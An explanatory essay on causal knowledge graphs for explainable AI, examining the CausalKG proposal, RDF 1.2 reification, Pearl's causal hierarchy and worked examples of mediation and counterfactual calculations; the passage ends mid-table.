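# Causal knowledge graphs for explainability: interventions and counterfactuals over stored causal relations

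## Knowledge graphs, causal models and what an explanation is about

A causal knowledge graph stores facts about a domain, such as road traffic or medicine, including facts about what causes what. Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to give people reasons for the outputs of machine-learning models, have turned to these graphs because a user who asks "why?" or "what if?" is usually asking about causes. In *CausalKG*, Jaimini and Sheth (2022) proposed that AI systems draw their explanations from a causal knowledge graph, using road collisions as their example. An explanation from the graph may describe the world, the machine-learning model, or neither, and its wording rarely shows which.

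*Beyond the Beep* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2026) describes BADAS-2.0, a system from the dashcam company Nexar that takes dashcam video and outputs only the probability that the car is about to be in a collision. Because the probability alone doesn't explain why a collision is likely, Nexar added a second model. This model receives the riskiest frame of the video, with boxes marking where the first model's attention fell, and writes a sentence about the hazard and a short command to the driver. Nexar wants answers such as "A pedestrian is stepping into the lane from the right sidewalk", followed by an instruction to brake.

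A user who asks why the alarm went off may want to know why a collision was about to happen. The answer, that a pedestrian was in the lane, is a domain explanation, which accounts for an event in the world to which the model applies. The user may instead want to know why the model gave a high number for this video and a low one for the last, which calls for a model explanation. The pedestrian may be part of both explanations. But if the network had responded to the brake lights of the car in front, the correct model explanation would be the brake lights, even though they are a poor explanation of the danger, which came from the pedestrian. An engineer who wants to know whether the system will detect the next pedestrian on a street with no other traffic needs the model explanation.

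Nexar's training procedure leans heavily towards the first. The company started with 8,680 videos with human-written descriptions, used a language model to condense each description into a one-sentence hazard and a command, and trained the explaining model to reproduce these. On 887 test cases, the model's command matched the human label word for word 43.6% of the time, up from 12.2% before training. That score measures agreement with a person who looked at the scene, so it would not drop if the collision predictor had reacted to something else. Goldshmidt and colleagues concede that the attention boxes are only a proxy for the predictor's state, and they leave explanations drawn from its internal features to future work.

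### When a correct explanation misleads

The opposite mistake, taking a true statement about a model for a statement about the world, is probably more common. In *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that correctly estimates a person's risk of a stroke from age, profession, exercise habits and body mass index. A standard tool can accurately report how much each input contributed to the estimate, but it would still be foolish to change jobs because of those scores. A new job would also alter the person's exercise and weight, and profession may matter to the model only because it is correlated with some third factor that raises the risk. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes the same mistake, in which an explanation correctly identifies causes inside the model but wrongly implies that they operate outside it.

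Loan decisions seem to be an exception because the bank's model makes the decision. Tull and colleagues give the example of a rejected applicant who learns that the loan would have been approved if they had earned £5,000 more and had two pets. This is true by definition of the bank's decision, but it is not a reliable guide to who repays. Getting two pets would help the applicant get the loan without making them more likely to repay it.

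*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between explaining a model and explaining the data in feature attribution. Chen and colleagues trained a simple model on American health-survey data to predict death within five years, but withheld body mass index from it. They then compared two versions of Shapley values, a method that divides the credit for an output among the inputs. One version gave body mass index no credit. The other, which lets credit spread between correlated features, gave it some, although the model had never received it. Chen and colleagues defended both versions for different uses. The first suits someone who wants to change a bank's decision. The second suits a biologist who wants to find genes that affect the response to a drug and has no interest in the particular model. In a simulation where 40 genes determined the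 response, the second version recovered more of them than the first. Being "true to the data" here still means reflecting its correlations, which is weaker than making a causal claim.

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes a chain in which a model approximates a phenomenon and an explanation approximates the model. Either approximation can fail while the other holds. A causal knowledge graph does not fit this chain on its own. People compile it from experts, texts or measurements of the domain, so it represents the phenomenon directly rather than the model. It must be connected to a model before it can explain that model.

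The field's vocabulary makes it easy to overlook the difference between explaining a model's output and explaining what the output is about. Jaimini and Sheth separate "model-based" from "domain" explainability, but they define the latter as giving human-understandable explanations for the results of machine-learning models. In their example, a medical guideline supplies the outside knowledge that explains a model's disease prediction. A guideline can explain why a patient is ill, but it explains why the model flagged the patient only if the model's computation follows the guideline, which somebody has to check.

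### Triples, and what "causes" adds

A knowledge graph holds its facts as triples, each made of a subject, a relation and an object. Jaimini, Henson and Sheth, in *Causal Neurosymbolic AI*, note that the things a triple connects can be objects, states, processes or events. Three facts about a road might read:

- (truck, drives in, right lane)
- (right lane, is next to, left lane)
- (snow, is a kind of, weather condition)

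The store is called a graph because it can be drawn with a point for every subject and object and an arrow between two points for every triple. A program can follow the arrows to combine facts that were entered separately. For example, it can work out from the first two triples that a car in the left lane has a truck beside it.

A causal triple has the same form. Jaimini and Sheth's collision example contains (driver distraction, causes, sudden lane change), (slippery road, causes, sudden lane change) and (sudden lane change, causes, collision). Unlike "is next to", "causes" implies that a change to the subject would tend to change the object, but a change to the object would not affect the subject.

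The triple does not record the strength of the causal relation, so a cause that almost always produces its effect looks the same as one that seldom does. It also omits the route from cause to effect. If someone adds (driver distraction, causes, collision), a reader cannot tell whether distraction leads to collisions only through the lane change or also in some other way, such as late braking. Conditions are missing too, although a sudden lane change is harmless when the next lane is empty. When two triples share the same object, a reader cannot tell whether either cause is enough or both must be present. Jaimini and Sheth make a related criticism of existing graphs such as ConceptNet and CauseNet, which record causation only as a link between two items, and their framework attaches mediators and effect sizes to the link.

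### Two kinds of causal model

Older tools from statistics and computer science, most of them due to Judea Pearl, fill these gaps. A causal Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles, in which each point is a variable with a set of possible values (distracted or not, slippery or dry) and each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given its direct causes. For the sudden lane change, the table has an entry for each combination of driver state and road condition, so it records how strong the causes are and how they combine.

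A structural causal model replaces the tables with equations. Each variable is a function of its direct causes and one unobserved term, which stands for everything else that affects it, such as the driver's reflexes or the state of the tyres. Given values for the unobserved terms, the equations determine every other variable.

A probability table gives the share of distracted drivers who swerve, but not which of them would have swerved anyway. Suppose distracted and attentive drivers swerve equally often. Distraction may have no effect on anyone, or it may make some drivers swerve and keep just as many others in their lane. The table is the same in both cases, but the equations differ because they specify what each driver would do with and without the distraction.

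In either kind of model, a variable can be a confounder or a mediator, and both roles matter for reading causal triples. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. For example, rain brings out umbrellas and causes collisions, so the two rise and fall together. A graph built from such a correlation could easily include the false triple (umbrellas, causes, collision). A mediator is a variable through which a cause acts on its effect, as when distraction leads to the sudden lane change that causes a collision.

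### Seeing, doing and imagining

An intervention, which Pearl writes as do(X = x), sets a variable to some value from outside. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) describes this on a graph as deleting every arrow that points into X, setting X to x, and working out the consequences for everything downstream. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) defines it in a structural causal model as replacing one equation with a constant and keeping the rest. Setting a variable differs from observing it because those arrows are deleted. A street without umbrellas is probably dry, so collisions are less likely there. But a ban on umbrellas, do(umbrellas = none), removes the arrow from rain to umbrellas and leaves the rain and the collisions as they were.

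A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in one particular case had something been different. Computing it means inferring the unobserved terms for that case from what did happen, holding them fixed, changing one thing and working through the model's equations. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) points out that questions about interventions are typically about the future, while counterfactuals are about past events.

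The three levels of Pearl's hierarchy are association, intervention and counterfactual. Each level requires stronger assumptions than the one before, and *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) assigns a different kind of model to each.

| Level | A question about the collision | Model it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How likely is a crash, given that the driver is on the phone? | A Bayesian network, whose arrows need not stand for causes |
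| Intervention | How likely would a crash be if phones stopped working in moving cars? | A causal Bayesian network |
| Counterfactual | This driver was on the phone, the road was icy and the car crashed. Would it have crashed with the phone switched off? | A structural causal model |

Under this assignment, the CausalKG proposal has a problem from the start, because it offers counterfactual answers but takes its causal content from a causal Bayesian network.

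"Counterfactual" has a second meaning in explainable AI, which has caused confusion. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the model's output, as in the salary and pets examples. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) contrasts causal inference, which concerns outcomes in the real world, with these explanations, which concern the predicted outcome. Tull and colleagues add that, without further causal assumptions, changing one input while holding the others fixed is not a counterfactual in Pearl's sense, because changing one feature in the real world usually changes others.

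Pearl's questions can therefore apply to traffic or to the software that predicts risk. If the pedestrian in front of the Nexar camera had stayed on the sidewalk, the car would have driven on safely. That is a claim about traffic, and a causal model of traffic can support it. Erasing the pedestrian from the video might or might not lower the risk score. Knowledge about traffic isn't enough to tell, so someone has to run the predictor on the altered video or know how it computes its score.

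### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation of a model is faithful if it matches what determined the model's output, and plausible if it sounds right to the reader. Readers can judge plausibility without knowing anything about the model, by comparing the explanation with the scene and with common sense. So even if an account of the hazard is fluent, sensible and true, that is weak evidence that it is faithful.

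Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, measured the gap between reasoning and planning in driving models that write out their reasoning before planning a path. The models received camera images and a text that listed the car's speed, recent positions and route. With images and written reasoning, the main model scored 92.56 on a planning benchmark over a three-second horizon. A version trained without images or reasoning scored 92.92. When the model had images and reasoning but no text input, the score fell to 54.56.

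Comparing separately trained versions only shows that reasoning is unnecessary, so Song and colleagues also intervened on a single model. They replaced the driving decision in its written reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, then let it generate the plan. The score fell from 92.56 to 92.39. In another test they mirrored the car's recorded sideways movement, and in every sample they inspected, the written reasoning correctly supported one manoeuvre but the plan was for the opposite one. The reasoning was plausible, and often correct about the road, but it had almost no effect on the plan. Most of these experiments used fine-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters, with a smaller check on GPT-4o, so the results may not hold for newer and larger systems.

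A later benchmark gives no reason to assume that the problem has gone away. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 models on causal questions about real street scenes, such as whether the car would behave differently if a given pedestrian or parked vehicle were absent. The best model answered 70.6% correctly. Across models, accuracy on these questions was not statistically related to the accuracy of the paths they planned under the same changed conditions. Thirteen models is a small sample for a correlation. The benchmark also compares the two abilities without tracing whether one contributes to the other, so it is less direct evidence about faithfulness than the substitution test.

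Faithful causal explanations are possible where the decision procedure can be inspected. Love and colleagues work with robots that run on behaviour trees, which are diagrams of checks and actions that the robot steps through in order. Their program builds a causal model from the tree and searches it for answers. Asked why the robot ended a memory exercise instead of repeating the sequence, the program can reply that the user's frustration was at 0.8, and that at 0.7 or below the robot would have repeated it. The answer can be faithful because the causal model and the robot's behaviour come from the same tree. The program also uses domain knowledge, for example about how one feature of the robot's surroundings affects another, and these claims about the world can be wrong even when the account of the tree is exact.

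## The CausalKG proposal: what the graph stores and how it is built

CausalKG starts from a causal model of the domain, whereas the robot program of Love and colleagues builds its causal model from the behaviour tree that controls the robot. Jaimini and Sheth take a causal model of road accidents, copy its arrows into a knowledge graph and propose to use the graph to answer questions about accidents. In their eight-page article, published in the magazine *IEEE Internet Computing* in a department on knowledge graphs that Sheth edits, they argue for this way of storing causal knowledge and give one worked example.

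Jaimini and Sheth begin with two existing graphs. ConceptNet connects common words and phrases, many of them supplied by the public. CauseNet holds causal links that a program extracted from web pages and Wikipedia. They object that both graphs lack mediators and effect sizes, and that their causal links connect noun phrases rather than entities. An entity for a lane change can also link to vehicles, lanes and drivers, so a program can follow those links to related facts. The objection about mediators is slightly too strong for CauseNet. In *An Ontology Design Pattern for Representing Causality*, Jaimini, Henson and Sheth (2023) credit it with introducing mediators to knowledge graphs by treating causation as transitive, so that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C through B.

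A causal Bayesian network already has effect sizes and can predict the results of interventions, but Jaimini and Sheth give two reasons to move it into a knowledge graph. The graph's other facts can suggest variables that the network's author overlooked, and its vocabulary makes the answers easier for people to understand. For example, an investigator who follows links from the vehicles in a crash might find a blind spot and ask whether it mattered. But if the network has no arrows to or from the blind spot, the investigator can't calculate an answer until someone adds them.

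Jaimini and Sheth also make the stronger claim that a Bayesian network and observational data cannot support interventional and counterfactual reasoning on their own, and that the causal knowledge in the graph makes such reasoning possible. This claim is hard to accept because the graph gets its causal knowledge from the network.

### Building the collision graph

Building the graph takes three steps. The first requires a causal Bayesian network and a set of observations from the domain. The collision network starts from phone use, alcohol, snow and rain, which nothing else in the network affects. Phone use can distract the driver, and snow or rain can make the road slippery. Distraction and a slippery road can each lead to the sudden lane change, which can cause a collision.

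The second step adds an ontology, a formal vocabulary for the kinds of things in a domain and the possible relations between them. Jaimini and Sheth's causal ontology has three classes: treatment (the cause under study), mediator and outcome. It also has a "causes" relation and a "causesWith" relation, which they do not define, and places for three numbers: the total causal effect, the natural direct effect and the natural indirect effect. They merge this vocabulary with an existing ontology of driving scenes, so that one graph can describe both where the vehicles are and what causes them to collide.

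In the third step, the builder estimates the total, direct, and indirect effects and stores them with the causal relations. The total effect is the whole influence of a cause on an outcome, the direct effect is the influence that bypasses the mediator, and the indirect effect is the influence that passes through it. One diagram in the article shows a total effect of 12.51, and another shows a direct effect of 7.06 and an indirect effect of 10.68, but these are illustrations with no named variables or units. Jaimini and Sheth write that they estimated the effects for the collision network from an autonomous-driving dataset, but they do not name the dataset or discuss the values.

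The finished graph also gives each node a conditional probability from the network. If this is a single number, the graph loses much of the network's information. The network's table for the sudden lane change has four entries, and a user needs all of them to work out how the two causes combine.

### Attaching details to a causal triple

Knowledge graphs often use the Resource Description Framework (RDF), a standard format for triples on the web. Its triples have no room for a mediator or an effect size. Suppose someone wants to record that distraction causes collisions through a sudden lane change, with an invented effect weight of 0.7. The plain triple holds only part of this:

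```
distraction   causes   collision
```

Adding a second triple, (distraction, has effect weight, 0.7), would attach the number to the distraction node. Distraction also causes lane changes, perhaps with a weight of 0.9. A reader who found both weights on the same node could not tell which effect each belonged to.

The older solution is reification, which turns the relation into a thing with its own name. In the layout that Jaimini and colleagues adopted in 2023, the example becomes:

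```
link1   is a                Causes
link1   has treatment       distraction
link1   has mediator        lane change
link1   has outcome         collision
link1   has effect weight   0.7
```

The graph now has a place for every detail, but it no longer has an arrow from distraction to collision. A program that looks for "causes" arrows will miss the relation unless its programmer has allowed for the extra node. Jaimini and Sheth find this complex and unintuitive. KGC's *RDF 1.2 Status Report* (2026), the summary of a conference talk, describes reification as a feature that has been in RDF since its first draft and has always been unpopular.

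Jaimini and Sheth chose RDF-star, an extension of RDF in which a whole triple can be the subject of another triple:

```
<< distraction causes collision >>   has mediator        lane change
<< distraction causes collision >>   has effect weight   0.7
```

The RDF-star version looks more like the original causal network, because the nodes are events and causation is an arrow between them. This makes it more convenient, but Jaimini and colleagues point out that it contains the same information as the reified version of their example, so the choice of format doesn't affect which causal questions the graph can answer.

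The web's standards body, W3C, has since changed the feature on which CausalKG relies. An early draft of the next version of RDF, W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Syntax* (2023), still allowed a triple to be the subject of another triple. Under W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), a triple can appear inside another only as its object. Details such as a weight therefore go on a separate node, called a reifier, which points to the triple:

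```
distraction   causes              collision
link1         reifies             <<( distraction causes collision )>>
link1         has mediator        lane change
link1         has effect weight   0.7
```

The first line is necessary because placing a triple inside another triple does not assert that it is true. With that line, the graph has both the plain arrow and a node for the details. Authors can still write the double brackets of RDF-star, which W3C tutorial slides present as shorthand for the longer form, but existing files may now have a slightly different meaning. For example, the two RDF-star lines above would create two unnamed reifiers, one with the mediator and one with the weight, unless the author gave both the same name.

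The new arrangement is arguably better for causal knowledge than the one Jaimini and Sheth used. Several reifiers can point to the same triple, so a graph can record that one study found a weight of 0.7 on motorways and another found 0.2 in towns, without mixing up their details. It can also record someone's claim that umbrellas cause collisions without asserting that they do. W3C published the 2026 document in April as a candidate recommendation, a stage for gathering experience from people who implement the format. The document was still at that stage in late August, and RDF 1.1, which has no triples inside triples, was still the official standard.

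### Three kinds of explainability

Jaimini and Sheth distinguish statistical, context and domain explainability. They introduce the three types with the textbook example of ice-cream sales and drownings, which rise together because hot weather increases both, and then ask a question about driving for each type.

| Kind | Ice cream and drownings | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Sales and drownings rise together | How likely is a crash if the driver is distracted? |
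| Context | What if the weather were cold? | What if the driver is distracted? |
| Domain | Did a lack of supervision at the pool cause the increase in drownings? | Was the collision due to phone use or the slippery road? |

The rows correspond to Pearl's levels of association, intervention and counterfactual. For domain explainability, Jaimini and Sheth also use a definition they attribute to David Hume, under which a cause is necessary and sufficient for its effect. Their own example does not meet this definition, because distraction is neither necessary for a sudden lane change (a slippery road can also produce one) nor sufficient (a distracted driver may stay in lane). The same is true of the slippery road, so on a strict reading the answer to their question about the collision would be "neither". It would be more useful to ask whether this car would have crashed with the phone switched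 off, but that is a counterfactual question, which the network behind the graph cannot answer.

All three driving questions are about the crash, not the output of a machine-learning model. This is because Jaimini and Sheth distinguish model-based from domain explainability early in the article and say they will use "explainability" to mean the domain kind from then on. Their first definition of the term still concerns the results of a machine-learning model, but they later use it to mean explaining the causal relations in the domain, which is the only one of the two meanings that fits the collision graph.

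Elsewhere in the article, Jaimini and Sheth ask whether an automated car would stop or keep moving if a pedestrian were jaywalking, and how it would respond to a pedestrian if it failed to detect the stop line. The answers depend on the car's software, but the collision network models a human driver with a phone and has no variables for what the software detects or how it plans. An engineer could add these variables, but would need evidence from the car's software to set their probabilities.

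The article does not test the proposal, so its claims that the graph can improve the accuracy of AI systems and help people understand them are still hypotheses. It has no trained predictor whose outputs the graph explains, no measure of accuracy and no study with users. Jaimini and Sheth list questions that the total, direct and indirect effects would answer, but they do not compute the answers. They also match the three effects to the basic, direct and indirect causes in an American mine-safety manual on investigating accidents. The match is loose, because an investigator uses those terms for different things that went wrong, while the three effects measure the influence of one cause.

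### Roles, events and weights

The 2023 paper turned the causal ontology into an ontology design pattern, a small template that other people can adapt to their own domains. Its most useful change was to make treatment, mediator and outcome roles within a particular causal relation, where they had been classes of things. In the collision example, the lane change is an outcome of distraction, a treatment that leads to the collision and a mediator between the two, and the graph can now record which role it has in each case.

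Each causal relation in the pattern has exactly one treatment and one outcome, with any number of mediators. Two causes of the same event therefore need two relations, and neither can record an interaction between the causes, such as a slippery road being dangerous mainly when the driver is also distracted. "CausesWith" might have recorded this, but the new pattern has no equivalent.

Jaimini and colleagues also separate abstract events, such as "patient is coughing", from concrete ones, such as "John Doe is coughing". Explanations need both, because a causal network usually describes events in general, while a person asking about a crash wants to know what caused that particular crash. The pattern can link the two by recording the concrete event's abstract type. But a cause named in a general relation may be present in a case without having produced the outcome. If a driver was on the phone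 on an icy road, both "distraction causes collisions" and "slippery roads cause collisions" apply to the crash, and looking them up does not show which of them was responsible.

The paper lists questions that a graph built to the pattern should support, using the example of a sprinkler, rain and a slippery pavement. A program can answer some of them by lookup. To find what is responsible for the slippery pavement, it searches for causal relations with that outcome and returns their treatments. It can look up the strength of the link between the sprinkler and the wet pavement in the same way. The list also includes the question of what would happen to the slipperiness if the pavement were not wet. A stored weight may give a rough idea of the answer, but calculating it requires the probabilities, since rain could have made the pavement wet even with the sprinkler off.

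Jaimini and colleagues leave those probabilities out, stating that their pattern does not focus on the probabilities and conditional dependencies of a Bayesian network. They mention two earlier systems that do. OntoBayes writes the probabilities into an ontology, and ByNowLife passes information in both directions between an ontology and a Bayesian network. Jaimini and colleagues say their pattern is still compatible with interventional and counterfactual reasoning because it has roles and effect weights. That claim is fair if the original network remains available to do the calculation, but without it the graph is only a summary of the network's results.

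Even the weights have no fixed meaning. The paper lets each application use a label such as strong, middling or weak, or a number that might run from 0 to 1, so a weight of 0.7 could mean different things in two graphs that follow the pattern.

*A Pattern for Modeling Causal Relations between Events* (Shimizu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) presents a rival pattern that makes nearly the opposite choices. It starts from where and when events happened, with examples from disaster management, and adds authoritative sources on which types of event can cause which others. The resulting relation states only that one event possibly causes another, without roles or effect weights. Jaimini and colleagues consider this a weakness because roles and effect weights are central to causal networks. But investigators explaining a particular accident often need the time and place first, and "possibly causes" accurately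 describes what they can establish. The 2023 paper by Jaimini and colleagues leaves time to future work, along with provenance, which would record whether a relation came from data or from an expert.

### Two formal definitions

Two later papers define a causal knowledge graph mathematically. Jaimini, Henson and Sheth (2024), in *CausalLP*, start with a set of entities *N*, a set of relations *R* and a set of ordinary triples *E*. They then add a set of causal links:

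`E_c ⊆ N_c × R_c × N_c × W_c`

Here `N_c` contains the entities that can be causes or effects, `R_c` the causal relations, and `W_c` the real-number weights. Each causal link is a triple with a weight, such as (distraction, causes, collision, 0.7).

Jaimini, Henson and Sheth (2024), in *HyperCausalLP*, replace the weight with a set of qualifiers:

`E_c ⊆ N_c × R_c × N_c × P(R_m × N_m)`

A qualifier is a pair, such as (has mediator, lane change). `R_m` contains the relations that a qualifier can use, and `N_m` contains the entities that can be mediators. `P` is the power set, the set of all subsets, so a link can have no qualifiers, one or several. The collision example becomes (distraction, causes, collision, {(has mediator, lane change)}).

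Neither definition covers everything in the 2022 design, which attached mediators and effect sizes to the same relation. *CausalLP* has weights but no mediators. *HyperCausalLP* adds mediators as qualifiers but leaves out weights, and its qualifiers cannot be numbers because each must be a causal entity. It would be easy to write a definition with both, and Jaimini and colleagues had already shown in 2023 how to store them together.

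In *CausalLP*, Jaimini and colleagues describe a weight as the total causal effect but write it as `EV[n_2 | do(n_1)]`, the expected value of the effect after an intervention on the cause. As written, this gives the level of the outcome, not the change due to the cause. If 3% of trips ended in a collision whether or not the driver was distracted, the expression would give 3% even though distraction had no effect. The total effect is this value minus the expected value without the cause.

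In the CausalKG experiment, however, the weights come from human ratings rather than interventions. The ratings are from CLEVRER-Humans, a dataset of simulated videos of colliding objects, for which people rated how responsible one event was for another, from 1 ("not responsible at all") to 5 ("extremely responsible"). A rating is a person's judgement about two events in one video, whereas a total effect is a prediction about what an intervention would do. People may judge simple collisions well, but an explanation that presented their ratings as measured effects would mislead its reader.

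### From explaining to completing the graph

In *Causal Neurosymbolic AI*, Jaimini and colleagues make the causal knowledge graph the middle layer of a three-layer architecture. Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit knowledge such as graphs or logical rules.

The bottom layer contains observations, other data about the domain and expert knowledge. Experts, algorithms or both use these to build a causal network. In the middle layer, the builder converts the network into a causal knowledge graph and merges it with an ordinary graph of the domain. The top layer turns the merged graph into an embedding, which represents each entity and relation as a list of numbers. A program learns these numbers from the triples in the graph and uses them for link prediction, which here means finding causal relations missing from the graph.

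Jaimini and colleagues write that the causal ontology "contains all of the information from a causal network", but this conflicts with their 2023 paper, which leaves out the network's probabilities. The same claim is nearly true by definition in *CausalLP*, where a causal network consists only of nodes, edges and weights, but it is false for a causal Bayesian network, which also has probability tables.

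The architecture also changes the graph's main purpose, from explanation in 2022 to filling gaps in the graph itself by 2024. The hope is that domain knowledge can make up for missing observations and reduce the problem of unmeasured confounders. It could help if it included the confounder. But the program finds new links that resemble patterns among the existing ones, so if those came from confounded data, it could reproduce the error.

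The meaning of "explanation" shifts in the two link-prediction papers, where "causal explanation" is the task of predicting the type of event that caused a given effect. For example, given that a yellow ball hit a blue cylinder, the program might rank "collide" above "enter" as the type of the preceding event. A correct guess about the domain can help someone looking for a cause, but it does not explain why any model produced its output. This includes the embedding itself, because a person cannot read its learned numbers as a reason for ranking one cause above another.

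## Theory: what can be computed from stored causal relations

A graph built to the CausalKG design holds causal arrows, some effect sizes and perhaps some probabilities. These are enough to answer a question only if the answer is identifiable. *Amortized Counterfactual Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Stumpf and Quinzan, 2026) calls an answer identifiable if every model under consideration that is consistent with the available information gives the same answer. If two such models give different answers, an explanation drawn from the graph may still sound definite, but it depends on a choice between the models made without evidence.

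### Interventions

A causal Bayesian network is enough to predict the result of an intervention on any of its variables. When nobody intervenes, the probability of a particular set of values is the product of one entry from each variable's table:

```
P(v1, ..., vn) = P(v1 | causes of v1) × ... × P(vn | causes of vn)
```

For do(X = x), the truncated factorisation drops the factor for X, fixes X at x in the remaining factors and changes nothing else:

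```
P(v1, ..., vn | do(X = x)) = product of P(vi | causes of vi) over every variable except X
```

Any set of values in which X is not x gets probability zero. Dropping the table for X has the same effect as deleting the arrows into X. The calculation assumes that intervening on one variable leaves the other tables unchanged. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, call this assumption modularity.

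Jaimini and Sheth's ice-cream example shows why the dropped factor matters. Suppose half of all days are hot, ice-cream sales are high on 80% of hot days and 20% of cold days, and the chance of a drowning is 0.010 on a hot day and 0.002 on a cold day. Then 80% of high-sales days are hot, so the chance of a drowning on a high-sales day is 0.8 × 0.010 + 0.2 × 0.002 = 0.0084. Only 20% of low-sales days are hot, so the chance on a low-sales day is 0.2 × 0.010 + 0.8 × 0.002 = 0.0036. Sales figures are therefore useful for predicting drownings.

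Suppose the town forces sales up every day by giving ice cream away. Days with high sales are no longer mostly hot, because do(sales = high) removes the arrow from weather to sales. Half of the days are hot, as before, so the chance of a drowning is 0.5 × 0.010 + 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.006. The chance is also 0.006 if the town bans ice cream.

Backdoor adjustment reaches the same result without the full network:

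```
P(y | do(x)) = sum over z of P(y | x, z) × P(z)
```

The formula is valid if no variable in Z is an effect of X and Z blocks every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. The weather meets both conditions here. The adjustment weights the two kinds of day by how common they are overall, whereas a prediction from observed high sales weights them by how common they are among days with high sales (80% and 20%).

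These results depend on the weather being in the graph. If the graph's builder had left it out and drawn an arrow from sales to drownings, the truncated factorisation would have returned 0.0084 and 0.0036 as the results of setting sales. Closing the ice-cream stands would then appear to more than halve the risk on a busy day, and a reader could not detect the mistake from the stored numbers.

Sometimes the builder knows that two variables may share a cause but has no data on that cause. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) gives procedures for such cases. The procedures are complete, meaning that if one finds no formula for the answer, none exists without further assumptions. A program that used them could then decline to answer instead of guessing. But the graph would have to record which pairs of variables may share an unmeasured cause, and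 the CausalKG ontology has no relation for this, unless "causesWith", which it leaves undefined, is meant for that purpose.

A stored total effect is much less flexible than the network because it answers only the question it was calculated for. For example, the average effect of distraction on collisions cannot be converted into the effect on icy roads. The network's tables can supply the average effect and, if they include the road surface, the effect on icy roads as well.

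### Direct and indirect effects

The natural direct and indirect effects in CausalKG come from Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper he first presented in 2001. Let D stand for distraction, L for a sudden lane change and C for a collision, each of them 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that an attentive driver changes lanes with probability 0.1 and a distracted one with probability 0.4. Suppose also that nothing confounds the three variables and that the chance of a collision is as follows:

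| | No lane change | Lane change |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive driver | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Distracted driver | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Distraction affects collisions here both through the lane change and directly.

The total effect is the change in the chance of a collision when D goes from 0 to 1. For the direct effect, D goes from 0 to 1 but each driver makes the lane change only if they would have made it while attentive. For the indirect effect, the drivers stay attentive but each changes lanes as they would have done while distracted. The tables give:

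```
total    = (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.20) − (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.05) = 0.092 − 0.014 = 0.078
direct   = 0.9 × (0.02 − 0.01) + 0.1 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.024
indirect = 0.01 × (0.6 − 0.9) + 0.05 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.012
```

The direct and indirect effects add up to 0.036, less than half of the total. The remaining 0.042 comes from distracted drivers making extra lane changes, which are four times as dangerous for them as for attentive drivers. Neither effect includes this combination, because the direct effect leaves out the extra lane changes and the indirect effect leaves out the distracted drivers.

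Pearl proved that the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. Here, the reverse indirect effect is the change in distracted drivers' chance of a collision if they stayed distracted but changed lanes only as often as they would while attentive. That change is 0.02 × (0.9 − 0.6) + 0.20 × (0.1 − 0.4) = −0.054. Subtracting it from the direct effect of 0.024 gives the total effect, 0.024 − (−0.054) = 0.078. In a linear model, the reverse indirect effect is the negative of the forward one, which is why people expect the direct and indirect effects to add up to the total.

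A lane-keeping system that prevents the lane changes caused by distraction would lower distracted drivers' chance of a collision by 0.054. Someone deciding whether to buy the system would underestimate this benefit by a factor of more than four if they used the stored indirect effect of 0.012 instead.

A "natural indirect effect" stored in a graph could follow either of two definitions, which can give different values. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) defines it with the treatment on throughout, which gives 0.054 in this example, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect by definition. Jaimini and Sheth's wording fits either definition because they state how the mediator behaves in the indirect effect but not whether the treatment is on or off.

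Their illustrative direct effect of 7.06 is 56% of the total effect of 12.51, and their indirect effect of 10.68 is 85% of it, so the two cannot be read as shares of the total. Under Pearl's definitions, all three numbers can come from one model only if the cause and the mediator partly substitute for each other, so that each adds less when the other is present. The reverse indirect effect would then be 7.06 − 12.51 = −5.45, about half the size of the forward one. The three numbers cannot come from one model if it is linear, or if the indirect effect has its 2018 definition.

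A total effect can also hide direct and indirect effects that cancel each other. Pearl discusses a contraceptive pill that is suspected of causing blood clots but also prevents pregnancy, which itself makes clots more likely. If the two effects cancelled, a graph that stored only the total effect would show a weight of zero, even though the pill would be dangerous to women who would not have become pregnant without it.

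### Counterfactuals

Suppose a distracted driver changed lanes, and an investigator asks whether the driver would have done so while attentive. To answer, the investigator needs an equation for the lane change. In one possible equation, an unobserved term U, spread evenly between 0 and 1, stands for everything else about the driver and the moment. An attentive driver changes lanes if U is below 0.1, and a distracted driver if U is below 0.4, which reproduces the probabilities in the mediation example. Pearl's method then has three steps:

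1. Abduction: infer U from the facts of the case. The driver was distracted and changed lanes, so U is below 0.4.
2. Action: set D to 0, as in an intervention.
3. Prediction: work through the equation with the inferred U. An attentive driver changes lanes only if U is below 0.1. Since U is spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, the probability is 0.25.

The 25% depends on the equation as well as the probabilities. If distracted drivers instead changed lanes when U was above 0.6, 40% of them would still do so, but none of those drivers would have changed lanes while attentive, so the answer would be 0%. No record of how often drivers change lanes could be used to tell which equation was right.

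Two simple models illustrate the same point in its most extreme form. Let X be 0 or 1, and let U be a fair coin, also 0 or 1, independent of X. In one model, Y = U, so X has no effect on Y. In the other, Y = X xor U, which is 1 when X and U differ and 0 otherwise, so changing X always changes Y.

| | Y = U | Y = X xor U |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Y = 1 after do(X = 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
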